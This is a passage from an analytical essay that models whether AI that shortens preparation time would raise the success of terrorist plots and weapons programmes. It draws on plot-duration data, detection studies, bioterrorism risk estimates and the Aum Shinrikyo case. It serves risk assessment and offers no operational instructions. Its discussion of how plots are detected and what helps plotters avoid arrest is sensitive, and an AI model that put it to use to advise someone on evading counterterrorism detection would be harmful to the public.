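How much speed helps therefore depends on what the stopping rate consists of. Some dangers grow with time. Money runs out, members fall ill or quarrel, and police may arrest someone over an unrelated crime. Other dangers come with particular actions, such as approaching a new recruit. Suppose that each kind makes up half of the stopping rate for the group of twelve. AI that doubles the pace then raises the group's chance from 33 to 40 per cent, rather than to the 50 per cent it would reach if all the dangers depended on time.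 If AI also makes some risky steps unnecessary, the gain is larger, because the group avoids the chance of detection that came with those steps.

Heads of security agencies seem to think that fast plots are harder to stop. In 2017 Andrew Parker, then head of the British security service MI5, said that some attacks went from first idea to action in a few days, which could make threats harder to detect and "give us a smaller window to intervene", according to HuffPost's *Terror Plots Being Planned To Point Of Execution Within Days*. In 2022 FBI director Christopher Wray told a Senate hearing that extremists acting alone or in small groups were leaving "fewer dots to connect and less time in which to connect them", as HSToday reported.

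Wray's phrase covers both possibilities, since "fewer dots" refers to activity and "less time" refers to calendar time. But the quick attacks that worried the two men were mostly simple. Parker mentioned knives and vehicles as well as bombs, and Wray was speaking shortly after two mass shootings. Someone who attacks with a kitchen knife has little to prepare, so there is little for anyone to notice, unlike with a group that does four years of complicated work in two. Wray was also asking for a larger budget at the time. Their statements are reasonable evidence that short plots give the authorities fewer chances, but weaker evidence that speeding up a given project would also reduce those chances.

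A later version of the queue model gives some theoretical support. In *Optimal control of a terror queue*, Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues (2016) calculated how many agents a government should employ against terrorists of differing efficiency. Inefficient terrorists give agents many chances to detect them, so a few agents are enough. Agents achieve relatively little against highly efficient terrorists, so the best number is again small. Employing many agents is worthwhile only against moderately efficient terrorists. This resembles the P(1 − P) rule, under which a change in speed also matters most for attackers whose success is in doubt. If AI made many moderately efficient terrorists highly efficient, governments could usefully do less. But this result comes from a model and depends on its assumptions about how detection works.

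### Haste, and what attackers do with saved time

A group that finishes sooner may also do the work badly. Suppose an attack by the group of twelve has a 60 per cent chance of working once the group is ready. Without AI, only a third of such groups get that far, so the overall chance of success is 20 per cent. If AI gets half of them to the point of attack but their rushed preparations work only 40 per cent of the time, there are more attacks, but the overall chance of success is still 20 per cent.

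This might not happen. AI that catches mistakes could make the attack more reliable as well as quicker, and a group that doesn't feel hurried could use some of the saved time to check its work. But an estimate of time saved is incomplete without an estimate of how well the finished attack would work.

Attackers might also use the time to attempt something bigger. Feinstein and Kaplan (2010), in *Analysis of a Strategic Terror Organization*, modelled an organisation that can choose between attacks it prepares in one period and larger ones that take two periods, need more resources and do more damage if they succeed. An organisation that became able to do two periods' work in one might switch to the larger attacks. Its chance of success could then stay the same while the expected harm went up, and a comparison of success rates would not show this.

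Governments can respond as well. *Socially efficient detection of terror plots* (Kaplan, 2015) models the contest as a game in which terrorists choose how often to attack, knowing that the state will adjust its number of agents. The jump from 20 to 33 per cent assumes that the government doesn't respond. A government that noticed faster plots might hire more agents, though each additional agent would help less. If the odds of detection are already eight to one, doubling the number of agents raises the share of plots detected only from 89 to 94 per cent.

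### Attackers who last, and attackers who return

Figures on terrorist groups suggest that an attacker who has already survived for several years may be unusually hard to stop. *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?* (Phillips, 2017) compared eight datasets and found that, on average, about half of groups did not outlast their first year, with figures ranging from 25 to 74 per cent. If about half of the remaining groups ended each year, well under 1 per cent of those that survived the first year would reach their tenth. In the four datasets for which Phillips gives the number, between 22 and 65 per cent did.

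Blomberg, Engel and Sawyer, in *On the Duration and Sustainability of Transnational Terrorist Organizations*, found a similar pattern among 1,414 groups that attacked across borders or struck foreign targets. Younger groups were more likely to disappear, and many were active only once. Both studies measure how long groups last, not how long they can keep one project going. A group can also drop out of Blomberg and colleagues' data because it stops attacking, even if its members are still together and planning something.

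The stopping rate could plausibly fall over time because groups learn to be careful, or because careless groups fail early and careful ones remain. In either case, a project that has already lasted three years has a better chance of surviving a fourth than the average for new projects would suggest. This favours the objection, because it concerns patient attackers, most of whom would already have survived for years.

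Differences between attackers can also make speed look more important than it is. Suppose there are 50 state laboratories and 50 careless loners like those in the table. Without AI, about 48 of the hundred finish. An analyst who didn't know there were two kinds of attacker would give each a 48 per cent chance of finishing, and would predict that doubling their speed with AI would raise this to 65 per cent. In fact it would rise to 53 per cent, because the laboratories were already likely to succeed and the loners would still be likely to fail.

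The same problem affects the illustration based on Kaplan's plots. If seven of the 35 were almost certain to reach an attempt and the other 28 had no chance, doubling everyone's speed would have left the share reaching an attempt at about 20 per cent. It would have risen to 33 per cent only if the plots were fairly similar. Thirty-five cases are too few to show which is closer to the truth, though it seems unlikely that none of the 28 came close.

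Finally, the race formula treats every stop as permanent, but real attackers sometimes start again. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, for example, went on to plan the attacks of 11 September after an earlier plan failed. Let r be the chance that an attacker who has to stop later resumes with the same prospects. Only permanent stops count, so the effective stopping rate falls from s to s(1 − r). For the group of twelve with r at 0.5, the chance of finishing is 50 per cent without AI and 67 per cent with it. With r at 0.9, the chance is 83 per cent without AI and 91 per cent with it, which is closer to the state laboratory's chances.

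The objection therefore depends less on how patient attackers are than on how often they can recover from setbacks. An organisation that loses its money may find another donor, and a hacking team that loses access to one network can usually try again. Recovery is much harder after an arrest. The 28 plots in Kaplan's data that police broke up ended in convictions, so few of those plotters could have resumed soon. Anyone who had sent or financed them, however, might have found replacements.

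## Why a shorter project may bring in more attackers

The race between finishing and stopping involves only attackers who have started. Other people may be willing to attack but never begin, because the work would take longer than they can give it. If AI cuts a four-year project to two years, some of them can start. AI could therefore lead to more attacks even if it doesn't improve the most patient attackers' chances of success.

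The *pool of actors* is everyone willing to attack who has the skill, resources and time that a project needs. A shorter project also costs less. Twelve people need 48 years' worth of living expenses for a four-year project, but only 24 for a two-year one.

### How quickly people drop out

A simple model gives every would-be attacker a limit on how long they will work, and assumes that they start only if the project fits within it. Let the number of people willing to commit at least t years be proportional to t⁻ᵃ. The exponent a measures how quickly people drop out as projects get longer. If AI cuts the time a project takes from T₀ to T₁, the pool grows by a factor of

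(T₀ / T₁)ᵃ

Halving the time doubles the pool when a is 1 and quadruples it when a is 2. If a is 0, the pool doesn't grow, because everyone willing to attack would work for as long as it took. Assuming that all attackers are "determined" amounts to setting a to 0.

Nobody knows the real value of a. The closest thing to a published estimate is an assumption in Righetti's bioterrorism study that half of the people still trying give up each time the required effort doubles, which corresponds to an a of 1. Under that assumption, out of 100 people who would spend a month on such a project, about 32 would spend three months, eight would spend a year and four would spend two years.

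His evidence is also consistent with other values of a. The biosecurity experts and forecasters he surveyed expected people to give up faster, especially on long projects. Their median answers imply an a of about 1.2 between three and six months, rising to 2.3 between one and two years. In a small set of real cases, mostly bomb plots and biological crimes, about half of the attackers seem to have planned for at least three months and between 5 and 25 per cent for at least two years. Those figures fit any value from about 0.3 to 1.2. The direct evidence is thin, and as a sanity check Righetti also looked at how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions.

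The growth factor also doesn't show how small the pool for a long project may be. If Righetti's curve continued to four years, only about 2 per cent of the people who would give a month would give that long. Halving the project to two years would double the pool, but only to 4 per cent. Cutting it to three months would raise it to about a third. Righetti concludes that AI would probably have to get novices to succeed within three to six months to add a lot of risk, and he considers that a fairly high bar.

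### Counting the extra attacks

The three invented attackers from the race formula show how the size of the pool combines with the chance of success. Suppose that, over some period, state laboratories start 4 projects, groups of twelve start 20, and careless loners start 200, and that AI doubles everyone's speed. The table shows how many projects reach the point of attack.

| Invented attacker | Projects | Finished without AI | Finished with AI, same projects | Finished with AI, twice as many groups and loners |
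|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected state laboratory | 4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Group of twelve | 20 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Careless loner | 200 | 11.8 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| All, rounded | 224 | 22 | 36 | 68 |

If the number of projects stays the same, AI raises the total from about 22 to 36. The laboratories account for only 0.17 of the extra 14, while the groups account for 3.3 and the loners for 10.5. An analyst who looked only at the laboratories would correctly find that AI hardly helps them, but would miss almost all of the increase.

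The last column adds newcomers, with *a* set to 1 for groups and loners. It keeps the number of laboratories the same, on the assumption that a state rarely decides against a weapon because it will take four years rather than two. The total is now 68, so newcomers add more finished projects than the speed-up adds among people who would have started anyway.

The figures in that column are probably too high. The newcomers are people who would not have spent four years on the project, so they would presumably give up sooner than the others. If the 20 new groups had twice the stopping rate of the original 20, a third of them would finish instead of half. The column could also count some people twice, because the stopping rate already covers anyone who starts a four-year project and gives up. Only people who would never have started should count as newcomers. Righetti's curve describes how long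 people keep going, which is slightly different from whether they start.

People also decide whether to start based on how long they expect the work to take. If AI makes a hard project look easy, the number of attackers could grow faster than the time the project actually takes falls, although many of the newcomers would fail. If AI shortens the work but few would-be attackers notice, the number may hardly grow.

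More attackers can also make each one harder to catch. In Kaplan's queue model, 40 of every 100 new plots succeeded. His equations imply that with 200 new plots a year and the same 30 agents, about 112 would succeed. More of the agents would be busy with plots they had already found, so the share that succeeds would rise from 40 to 56 per cent. If the original 100 plots moved twice as fast instead, about 52 would succeed. A real government would probably hire more agents, and inexperienced newcomers might be easier to spot than the model assumes. But if the model is roughly right, doubling the number of plotters would add far more successful attacks than doubling their speed.

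### Whose attacks do the most harm?

A supporter of the objection has a good reply, which is that the table counts a loner's attack as equal to a state's. If, in the version without newcomers, a laboratory's success does about 80 times as much harm as anyone else's, then laboratories add as much harm as everyone else combined, because 80 × 0.17 is about 14. More importantly, total harm rises by only about 9 per cent, whereas the number of finished projects rises by 63 per cent. Most of the harm would come from attackers who were going to succeed anyway, as the objection claims.

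Newcomers weaken this answer. If there were twice as many groups and loners, a laboratory's success would have to do about 270 times as much harm for the shares to be equal. The answer also depends on states using the weapons they build. States often keep weapons in reserve, while a loner who has prepared an attack probably means to carry it out. If only one laboratory in ten led to an attack, the figure of 80 would become 800.

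Whether such ratios are realistic depends on the weapon. A state's weapon could easily kill hundreds of times as many people as a loner with a gun. But a contagious disease spreads by itself, so the number of deaths depends less on the attacker's resources. Righetti uses the same expected toll for an epidemic, 2.5 million deaths, whether the person who starts it is a trained biologist or has no scientific education. However, he suggests that more skilled attackers might produce deadlier viruses, and his study leaves out states. The objector's answer is therefore strong for conventional attacks but much weaker for the attacks that AI companies worry about most.

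### Ability and motive

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei makes a similar argument about skill. He suggests that people able to release a plague seldom want to, and that AI could remove this protection by raising a "disturbed loner" to the level of a virologist with a doctorate. He compares the help to technical support for someone who can't fix their own computer, but lasting weeks or months. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible, but he thinks the risk of a major attack is serious when added up across millions of people and a few years.

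Amodei's argument assumes that many people want to cause mass death and lack only the ability, though it is hard to know how many there are. It would apply even if AI gave skilled attackers no help.

Righetti estimates that in his AI coaching scenario, the number of people able to make a known virus and get past the practical obstacles rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker rises about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent a year. The risk grows less than the number of capable people because most of those added are not trained biologists, and Righetti assumes they are less likely to try. He puts the yearly rate of attempts at 0.3 per million among biologists with doctorates and 0.03 per million among science graduates without AI.

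This seems to be the opposite of what Amodei believes about skill and motive. Righetti's reasons are that biologists are more aware of the possibility, and that people are more likely to attempt something they expect to manage. The second reason helps Amodei, because if ability encourages people to try, then AI that gives them the ability will also produce more attempts. Righetti doubles the graduates' rate in his AI scenario for this reason. The two men may disagree less than they seem to, since Amodei is describing who would like to cause mass death and Righetti is estimating who tries.

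All of these numbers are uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the yearly chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to nearly 13 per cent. The six experts and five forecasters who reviewed his work gave somewhat lower medians, of 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent with it.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones?

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the greater biological risk comes from many poorly equipped people or from a few powerful organisations. In their model, an attacker has to complete a series of independent steps, and the chance of completing each one rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. The model assumes that there are many weak attackers and very few strong ones.

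Researchers found that if an attack happens, a powerful attacker is likely to be behind it, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. This supports the objection, but when an attack requires fewer steps, weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a strong attacker passes each step 95 per cent of the time, a weak one passes 50 per cent of the time, and there are 100 weak attackers for every strong one. If a project has ten steps, the strong attacker has a 60 per cent chance of finishing it and each weak one has a chance of about one in a thousand. An attack is then about six times as likely to come from the strong attacker as from any of the weak ones. If the project has five steps, an attack is about four times as likely to come from a weak attacker as from the strong one.

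AI that made weak attackers better at every step could have much the same effect as removing steps, although doing a step faster isn't the same as removing it. If their chance of passing each of the ten steps rose from 50 to 70 per cent, they would be almost five times as likely as the strong attacker to be the source.

All of this changes if one step is far harder than the rest. *Who Should We Fear More* reports that this step is then the main limit on attackers. It is a *binding step*, which determines how long the whole project takes or whether anyone can complete it at all. If a weak attacker passes one of the ten steps only once in 10,000 attempts, 100 such attackers have about a 1 per cent chance between them, even with perfect help on the other nine.

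Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biological weapons do have such a step. He thinks a new organism's design is not enough to work out how it would spread outside a laboratory. The missing information lies in the outside world, so he doesn't expect better biotechnology or AI to remove the obstacle. In his view, only a well-resourced programme that set out to do harm could produce a new agent capable of global catastrophe. He concludes that governments should focus more on finding such programmes than on controlling what large numbers of people can obtain.

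If Montague is right, shortening the other steps would bring in few new attackers for the most harmful attacks, and the objection would be stronger there. However, he relies on a theoretical argument because data is lacking. His argument also concerns new agents with worldwide effects, so it doesn't rule out smaller attacks or attacks with known agents. He says Sandberg and Nelson found that weak attackers make up most of the danger, but according to their abstract, this happens only when there are few enough steps.

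### Newcomers to cybercrime

Computer crime is a useful test of the pool argument because it already has many attackers at every skill level. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, identified the number of attackers as one of four factors behind the added risk, and none of the four dominated.

The study divides the increase in finished projects between the factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth. In the table of invented attackers, for example, newcomers double the number of groups of twelve, and AI multiplies each group's chance of finishing by 1.5, so finished projects triple. By the study's method, the larger pool accounts for 63 per cent of that increase and better chances for the rest.

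In the cyber scenarios, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. Under the estimates' assumptions, attackers who tried more often would run a greater risk of detection and would lack the infrastructure to keep going. The total number of attacks grew most in amateur phishing (tricking people with fake messages) and data theft by lone professionals, two scenarios at the lower end of RAND's scale. In the ransomware scenarios, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, more attackers targeted small companies, but hardly any more targeted large ones.

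This fits the idea that AI mainly brings in less capable attackers, and also the objector's answer about harm, since the newcomers went after smaller victims. But it is weak evidence for either, because most of the estimates came from language models simulating security experts. Nine human experts estimated one scenario, and they disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about chances of success. For these quantities, the language models' estimates were up to 70 per cent lower than the humans'. The number of attackers is therefore among the least certain parts of the calculation, even in a field with a lot of crime to study.

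### Would newcomers want a long project?

Some terrorism researchers doubt that AI will attract many people to complicated attacks. One version of their argument relies on "affordances", a psychologist's term for what a thing allows a particular user to do. AI's effect on terrorism depends on which of its capabilities terrorists find useful, and they have usually preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. On this view, AI has so far made propaganda and research more efficient without letting terrorists do much that they couldn't do before.

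The point about efficiency is compatible with the pool argument, since greater efficiency makes a project shorter. The preference for simple tools is a bigger problem for the pool argument. The threshold model assumes that someone willing to spend two years on an attack will choose a two-year project once there is one, but that person could instead drive a vehicle into a crowd next week. Sceptics also point out that people have long warned of terrorist cyberattacks. Hacking tools have been widely available for years, but investigators have not yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist group. Making a kind of attack easier evidently doesn't guarantee that terrorists will use it.

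*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), published by the Washington research institute CSIS, explains why such groups tend to be conservative. They lose money and people when an experiment fails, and lengthy testing gives the authorities more chances to find them. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. CSIS therefore expects "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" rather than a dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks.

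In the table, a modest increase in competence produces most of the extra attacks. Each loner's chance of finishing rises only from about 6 to 11 per cent, but there are 200 loners. So the CSIS forecast is a reason to expect that most additional attacks will be small, but not really a reason to expect few of them. CSIS makes an exception for cults and nihilists who want mass deaths and have no supporters to lose. They might well choose a long project if AI made it feasible, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

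Even if AI-aided attacks remain conventional, they could kill far more people. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article from September 2026, compares the Boston Marathon bombing, for which it gives a toll of 5, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. It attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI can help with. Saving time would probably draw few new attackers to simple bombings or shootings, because these don't take years anyway. But if AI raised the toll of one in ten Boston-scale attacks to that of Oklahoma City, the average toll would rise from 5 to about 21 with the same number of attackers.

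## Do longer plots fail more often?

The earlier examples used invented stopping rates. If time works against attackers, real plots that take longer to prepare should fail more often.

The most direct test is START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), a short study from the University of Maryland. It covers 504 plots in the United States from 1980 to 2015 by far-right, far-left, Islamist, environmental and other extremists. A plot counts as a success if the plotters carried out at least part of it, and as a failure if they cancelled it, their device failed completely or somebody stopped them. START measured a plot's length from the first known act of preparation to the planned date of the attack, and had both dates for 262 plots.

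| Length of preparation | Plots | At least partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 21 days | 60 | 83.3% |
| 22 to 90 days | 47 | 66.0% |
| 91 to 120 days | 16 | 37.5% |
| More than 120 days | 139 | 59.7% |

The success rate falls over the first four months, as one would expect if taking longer made plots more likely to fail. It then rises for the longest plots, which favours the objection. But the 37.5 per cent rate for plots that took three to four months comes from only 16 cases, and four more successes would have raised it to 62.5 per cent. Pooling the rows gives steadier figures. About 76 per cent of plots with up to 90 days of preparation succeeded, compared with 57 per cent of those with more.

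Much of that gap comes from the very short plots. Among plots that took more than three weeks, the success rate falls only from 66 per cent for those under 90 days to 57 per cent for longer ones. With so few cases, chance could easily produce that difference.

The figures also don't fit a constant daily chance of being stopped. Suppose the plots in the second row took 56 days on average, the middle of their range. If the daily chance of being stopped had stayed the same, about 41 per cent of 121-day plots would have succeeded, and about 7 per cent of year-long plots. In fact, 60 per cent of all plots over 120 days succeeded. Either the daily chance of being stopped falls as plots go on, or people who plan for longer are harder to stop.

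The last row holds more than half of the dated plots, and it groups a five-month plot with a five-year one. So we can't tell from the study whether four-year projects fail more often than two-year ones, which is the comparison that matters most for the objection.

### Preparation, and the number of people

START also counted known acts of preparation, such as meetings and purchases, in 342 plots. The success rate fell from 68 per cent for plots with at most two acts to 61 per cent for those with three to five, 54 per cent for six to ten, and 23.5 per cent for more than ten. Success fell more steadily with the number of acts than with the length of the plot, which fits Kaplan's suggestion that plotters get caught because of what they do.

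*Opportunity, Group Structure, Temporal Patterns, and Successful Outcomes of Far-Right Terrorism Incidents*, by Klein, Gruenewald and Smith (2016), offers some support for this. They used the same underlying database but looked only at the far right, and linked success to fewer preparatory activities. They describe their expectations as only partially supported.

The timing of preparation may explain why the longest plots don't do worse. In a 2008 article, the US National Institute of Justice reported that 72 per cent of known preparatory acts in its case studies took place within 30 days of the attack. If that is typical, there may be little for anyone to notice during most of the extra months when a plot lasts a year instead of three months.

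In START's figures, plots with more participants succeeded more often. People acting alone succeeded 50 per cent of the time, pairs and trios 61 per cent, and groups of four or more 73 per cent. This is surprising, since every additional member is another person who could reveal the plot. START suggests that a group can divide the preparation so that no one person attracts attention, but calls this "largely conjecture".

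Other studies found different results. LSE's *Vulnerable targets, lone actors, and unsophisticated weaponry are increasingly common trends* (2017), a summary by Klein, Gruenewald and Smith of their own work, reports that lone far-right attackers were more likely to succeed. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) found no significant difference between lone actors and others after allowing for many other factors. It also found that each extra connection to other extremists raised the odds of success by 26 per cent, while trying to recruit people for the plot lowered them by 82 per cent. This might explain some of the disagreement, since plotters may benefit from the allies they already have but put the plot at risk when they look for new ones.

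### Why length may not be the cause

Ambitious plots are longer and harder. According to figures from IUPUI, a university in Indianapolis, 56 per cent of the most sophisticated attacks involved six or more preparatory acts, compared with 15 per cent of the least sophisticated. The sophisticated ones also failed more often. Jensen and colleagues found that bombings and assassination attempts had 82 per cent lower odds of success than other violent plots. Their analysis didn't include plot length as a factor, so it can't separate the effects of difficulty and time.

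Different kinds of extremists also plan at different speeds. The National Institute of Justice found that planning cycles averaged 14 days for environmental extremists and 92 days for international terrorists, though the second figure covers only ten incidents and some plots took years. Environmental extremists account for a quarter of START's 504 plots, and they mostly attack property. In Jensen and colleagues' data, about 76 per cent of plots against property got as far as using a weapon or starting the sabotage, compared with 28 per cent of plots to kill or injure at least four people.

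Mixing different kinds of plots could alone make long plots look worse. Suppose every arsonist prepares for two weeks and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while every bomber prepares for six months and succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Longer plots then fail more often, but a bomber who finished in three months might do no better than one who took six.

The records may exaggerate the preparation behind failed plots. START took most of its data on preparatory acts from criminal charges and from the acts that prosecutors list to prove a conspiracy. Prosecutors can rely on the attack itself when a plot succeeds, but when police stop a plot early, the preparation is most of what they have to show a jury, so they have reason to document every meeting. A foiled plot could therefore seem to have started earlier and involved more work than a successful plot that took just as long.

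Informants distort the comparison further, because they can make a plot longer after the authorities have found it. *American jihadi terrorism* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2016) reports that over 64 per cent of unsuccessful jihadist plots in its American data involved confidential informants, and 42 per cent involved undercover agents. In one plot against an army base, the FBI watched the group for 15 months before making arrests. A comparison of lengths would count this as a long plot that failed, even though the FBI knew about it throughout those months.

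Gruenewald and colleagues also doubt that the plotters police stop are much like those who succeed. About two-thirds of the unsuccessful plotters in their data wanted to use bombs, but only 8 per cent of the fatal attacks involved bombs, excluding one series of sniper shootings. If many foiled plotters were never capable of an attack, their failure is weak evidence of how time affects plotters who are capable.

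These problems all make longer plots look more likely to fail than they are, but missing data on abandoned plans has the opposite effect. Researchers rarely learn about someone who spends a year on a plan and gives up. The University of Oslo's *Foiled plots* describes a chronology of European jihadism that includes a foiled plot only if there is evidence of intent, a target and practical steps. A person who only read and thought about an attack would leave no such evidence.

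Hegghammer and Ketchley (2025), in *Plots, Attacks, and the Measurement of Terrorism*, call the loss of plots on the way to an attack "plot attrition", and point out that political scientists usually count only the attacks. START's data also include foiled plots, but probably miss most of the abandoned ones. If the data are missing 100 plots that were abandoned after more than 90 days, the success rate for long plots would be 35 per cent instead of 57. Nobody knows how many such plots are missing, but the number could plausibly be large.

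### How the authorities find plots

Whether time or activity endangers plotters depends partly on how the authorities find them. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets at home and abroad. Outsiders such as the police stopped 128, 15 failed during the attempt, and the plotters called off nine. Dahl could not determine the cause for the other 24.

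Of the 128, 89 were domestic plots. Informants, undercover agents or public tips helped stop 66 of these, while chance encounters with the police helped stop only eight. Jensen and colleagues' newer data seem to show a similar pattern. Investigations of other crimes led the police to about 14 per cent of the foiled mass-casualty plots, while community tips accounted for 33 per cent and informants or undercover agents for 25 per cent.

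So most arrests seem to follow from contact with other people rather than from bad luck that accumulates day by day. The two overlap, though, since a longer plot also gives friends and neighbours more time to notice something. Dahl acknowledges that he studied only failures, so his figures can't show how often successful plots involved informants or tips.

START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson, includes successful plots as well as failed ones. Of 121 jihadist plots between 1993 and 2017, 15 succeeded completely and ten succeeded in part. Outsiders wholly or partly foiled 82 per cent of the plots.

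The study also records when the authorities discovered each plot, where the researchers could tell. The authorities discovered 61 plots while the plotters were still communicating their intentions, 20 during later preparation, and 30 only when the attack was under way. They learned of three more after making arrests for other reasons. Of the 61 plots discovered earliest, 26 still continued until there was a detailed plan or an apparent attack. The researchers think investigators probably let many of these continue so they could collect evidence, and in most of the cases that reached the final stage, undercover officers had supplied fake weapons.

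These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much speed could help. Excluding the three special cases, 30 of 111 plots, or 27 per cent, reached the final stage undiscovered. Suppose plotters worked twice as fast, and this halved their risk of discovery only during later preparation. The odds of getting through that stage would rise from 30:20 to 60:20, and about 34 per cent of all plots would reach the final stage undiscovered. If speed also halved the risk of early discovery, about 47 per cent would.

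I put more weight on the lower estimate. Someone who announces a plan to an informant in the first week gains little from being able to finish it in six months rather than twelve. But the 34 per cent would still mean about seven or eight more undiscovered plots, which matters when only 15 of the 121 succeeded completely.

### Shorter plots in recent decades

Extremist plots in the United States have become quicker and simpler without becoming more successful. Jensen and colleagues studied 1,433 extremist crimes and plots from 1990 to 2021. The average time from choosing a target to an attack or arrest was between one and two years, but in the last decade of the data 90 per cent of plots took less than a year. The share of plots that ended with the plotters using a weapon fell from 54 per cent in 1990–2000 to 38.5 per cent in 2011–2021.

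Faster preparation may still help plotters. They increasingly tried to kill many people instead of damaging property, and after 2001 the authorities assigned far more staff to stopping them. Either change could have hidden a benefit from speed. Still, anyone who expects shorter plots to succeed more often has to explain why the overall success rate fell as plots got shorter.

The newest counts are hard to compare with the older ones. WaterISAC's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the U.S*, which summarises a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counts 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in 2025, so plotters carried out 53 per cent of the total. Firearms featured in 69 per cent of incidents. A START database, described in HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S*, contains 2,976 incidents from 2023 to 2025, of which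 26 per cent caused casualties. It is broader and includes school and workplace violence, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. Many of these attacks needed little preparation, which makes them a poor guide to projects that take years.

### Do 90 per cent of terrorist groups die within a year?

The lifespans of the groups behind plots are another way to estimate how long attackers last. In a 1992 encyclopedia article, the terrorism scholar David Rapoport wrote that perhaps as many as 90 per cent of modern terrorist organisations last less than a year. Dozens of later works repeated the figure. Phillips points out that no global data set of terrorist groups existed when Rapoport made his estimate, and that Rapoport narrowed it to left-wing groups in the 2004 edition.

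Phillips found no support for either version, since at most 74 per cent of the groups in any of his data sets ended within a year. Four of the sets recorded ideology, and in those, 29 to 67 per cent of left-wing groups ended within a year. Left-wing groups ended sooner than ethnic and religious groups in all four, but often not by much.

The data sets differ so much because researchers disagree about what a group is. Small data sets probably miss obscure groups that carried out one attack and disappeared. When Phillips removed the three data sets with the fewest short-lived groups, the average rose from 52 to 68 per cent. The largest data sets, by contrast, may count an alias or a cell as a separate organisation. The political science blog Duck of Minerva reports that the average lifespan of a group ranges from two years in one data set to 21 in another.

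The 90 per cent claim would be awkward for both sides of the argument about AI. If 90 per cent of groups failed each year, only one in 10,000 would survive a four-year project, which would support critics of the objection who say that attackers hardly ever succeed eventually. But if AI halved the work, so that the project took two years, still only one group in 100 would survive.

Some terrorist groups last much longer than others, for reasons that also make them more dangerous. *¿Qué explica la supervivencia de los grupos terroristas?*, Phillips's review of ten quantitative studies, found that size and alliances with other groups were repeatedly associated with survival. Patience and resources therefore tend to go together, at least among terrorist groups.

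### Stopping rates for weak and strong attackers

These records give rough stopping rates to replace the invented ones. The American jihadist plots in Kaplan's data lasted 270 days on average and 80 per cent ended in arrest, which implies a stopping rate of about 1.1 a year if the rate was constant. For terrorist groups, Phillips reports that an average of 52 per cent ended in their first year, a rate of 0.73 a year. In the four data sets that follow groups to their tenth year, an average of about 42 per cent of the groups that survived the first year reached the tenth, so the rate after the first year was only about 0.1 a year.

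| Attacker | Stopping rate per year | Chance of lasting four years | Chance of lasting two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small plot in the United States | 1.1 | 1% | 11% |
| New terrorist group | 0.73 at first, then 0.1 | 36% | 43% |
| Group already a year old | 0.1 | 67% | 82% |

Almost no small plots that survive two years would survive four, so if AI cut a four-year project to two, nearly all of the resulting successes would be plots that would otherwise have failed. However, these plotters were mostly amateurs in a country that was searching hard for them. The gain from finishing sooner would be smaller if their risk of being caught came mainly from what they did rather than how long they took.

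New groups gain only seven percentage points, even though most of them fail. They are most likely to fail in the first year, and a two-year project has to get through that year as well. The benefit of speed therefore depends on when groups fail as well as how often.

The established group gains 15 percentage points. The objection is right that its chances are already good, but with a one-in-three chance of failure over four years, its success is not certain. These rates also measure the survival of the whole organisation, which can lose a laboratory, a leader or a plan and carry on. A single secret project inside it probably has a higher stopping rate. If that rate were 0.3 a year, the project's chance of surviving would be 30 per cent over four years and 55 per cent over two.

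## Do well-funded weapons programmes get there in the end?

Most plotters in the American records were amateurs with little money, but the objection is mainly about attackers with trained staff, large budgets and years to work. Several states and a few terrorist groups with these advantages have tried to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Historians know enough about these programmes to say roughly how often they succeeded and what held back the ones that failed.

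### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, probably came closer than any other terrorist group to the patient attacker described in the objection. It began as a yoga studio in the 1980s, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that he should hasten the end of the world. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Followers had donated hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a 2026 article by the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen in CTC Sentinel, the journal of a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. The cult recruited scientists and put a biologist with doctoral training in charge of its biological weapons.

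*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the cult's weapons work from interviews with insiders, some of them on death row. Asahara, the cult's leader, ordered biological weapons after it did badly in Japan's 1990 election. That year members tried to attack several sites in and around Tokyo, including the parliament, but nobody fell ill and the police noticed nothing. In the autumn the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum took the arrests to mean a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. It started again in 1992 and carried out more biological attacks in 1993, which also seem to have harmed nobody.

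The weapons were so ineffective that a member who fell into a vat of what should have been a deadly toxin nearly drowned but showed no sign of poisoning, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Danzig et al., Center for a New American Security, 2011). Bleek recounts that Asahara eventually decided American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

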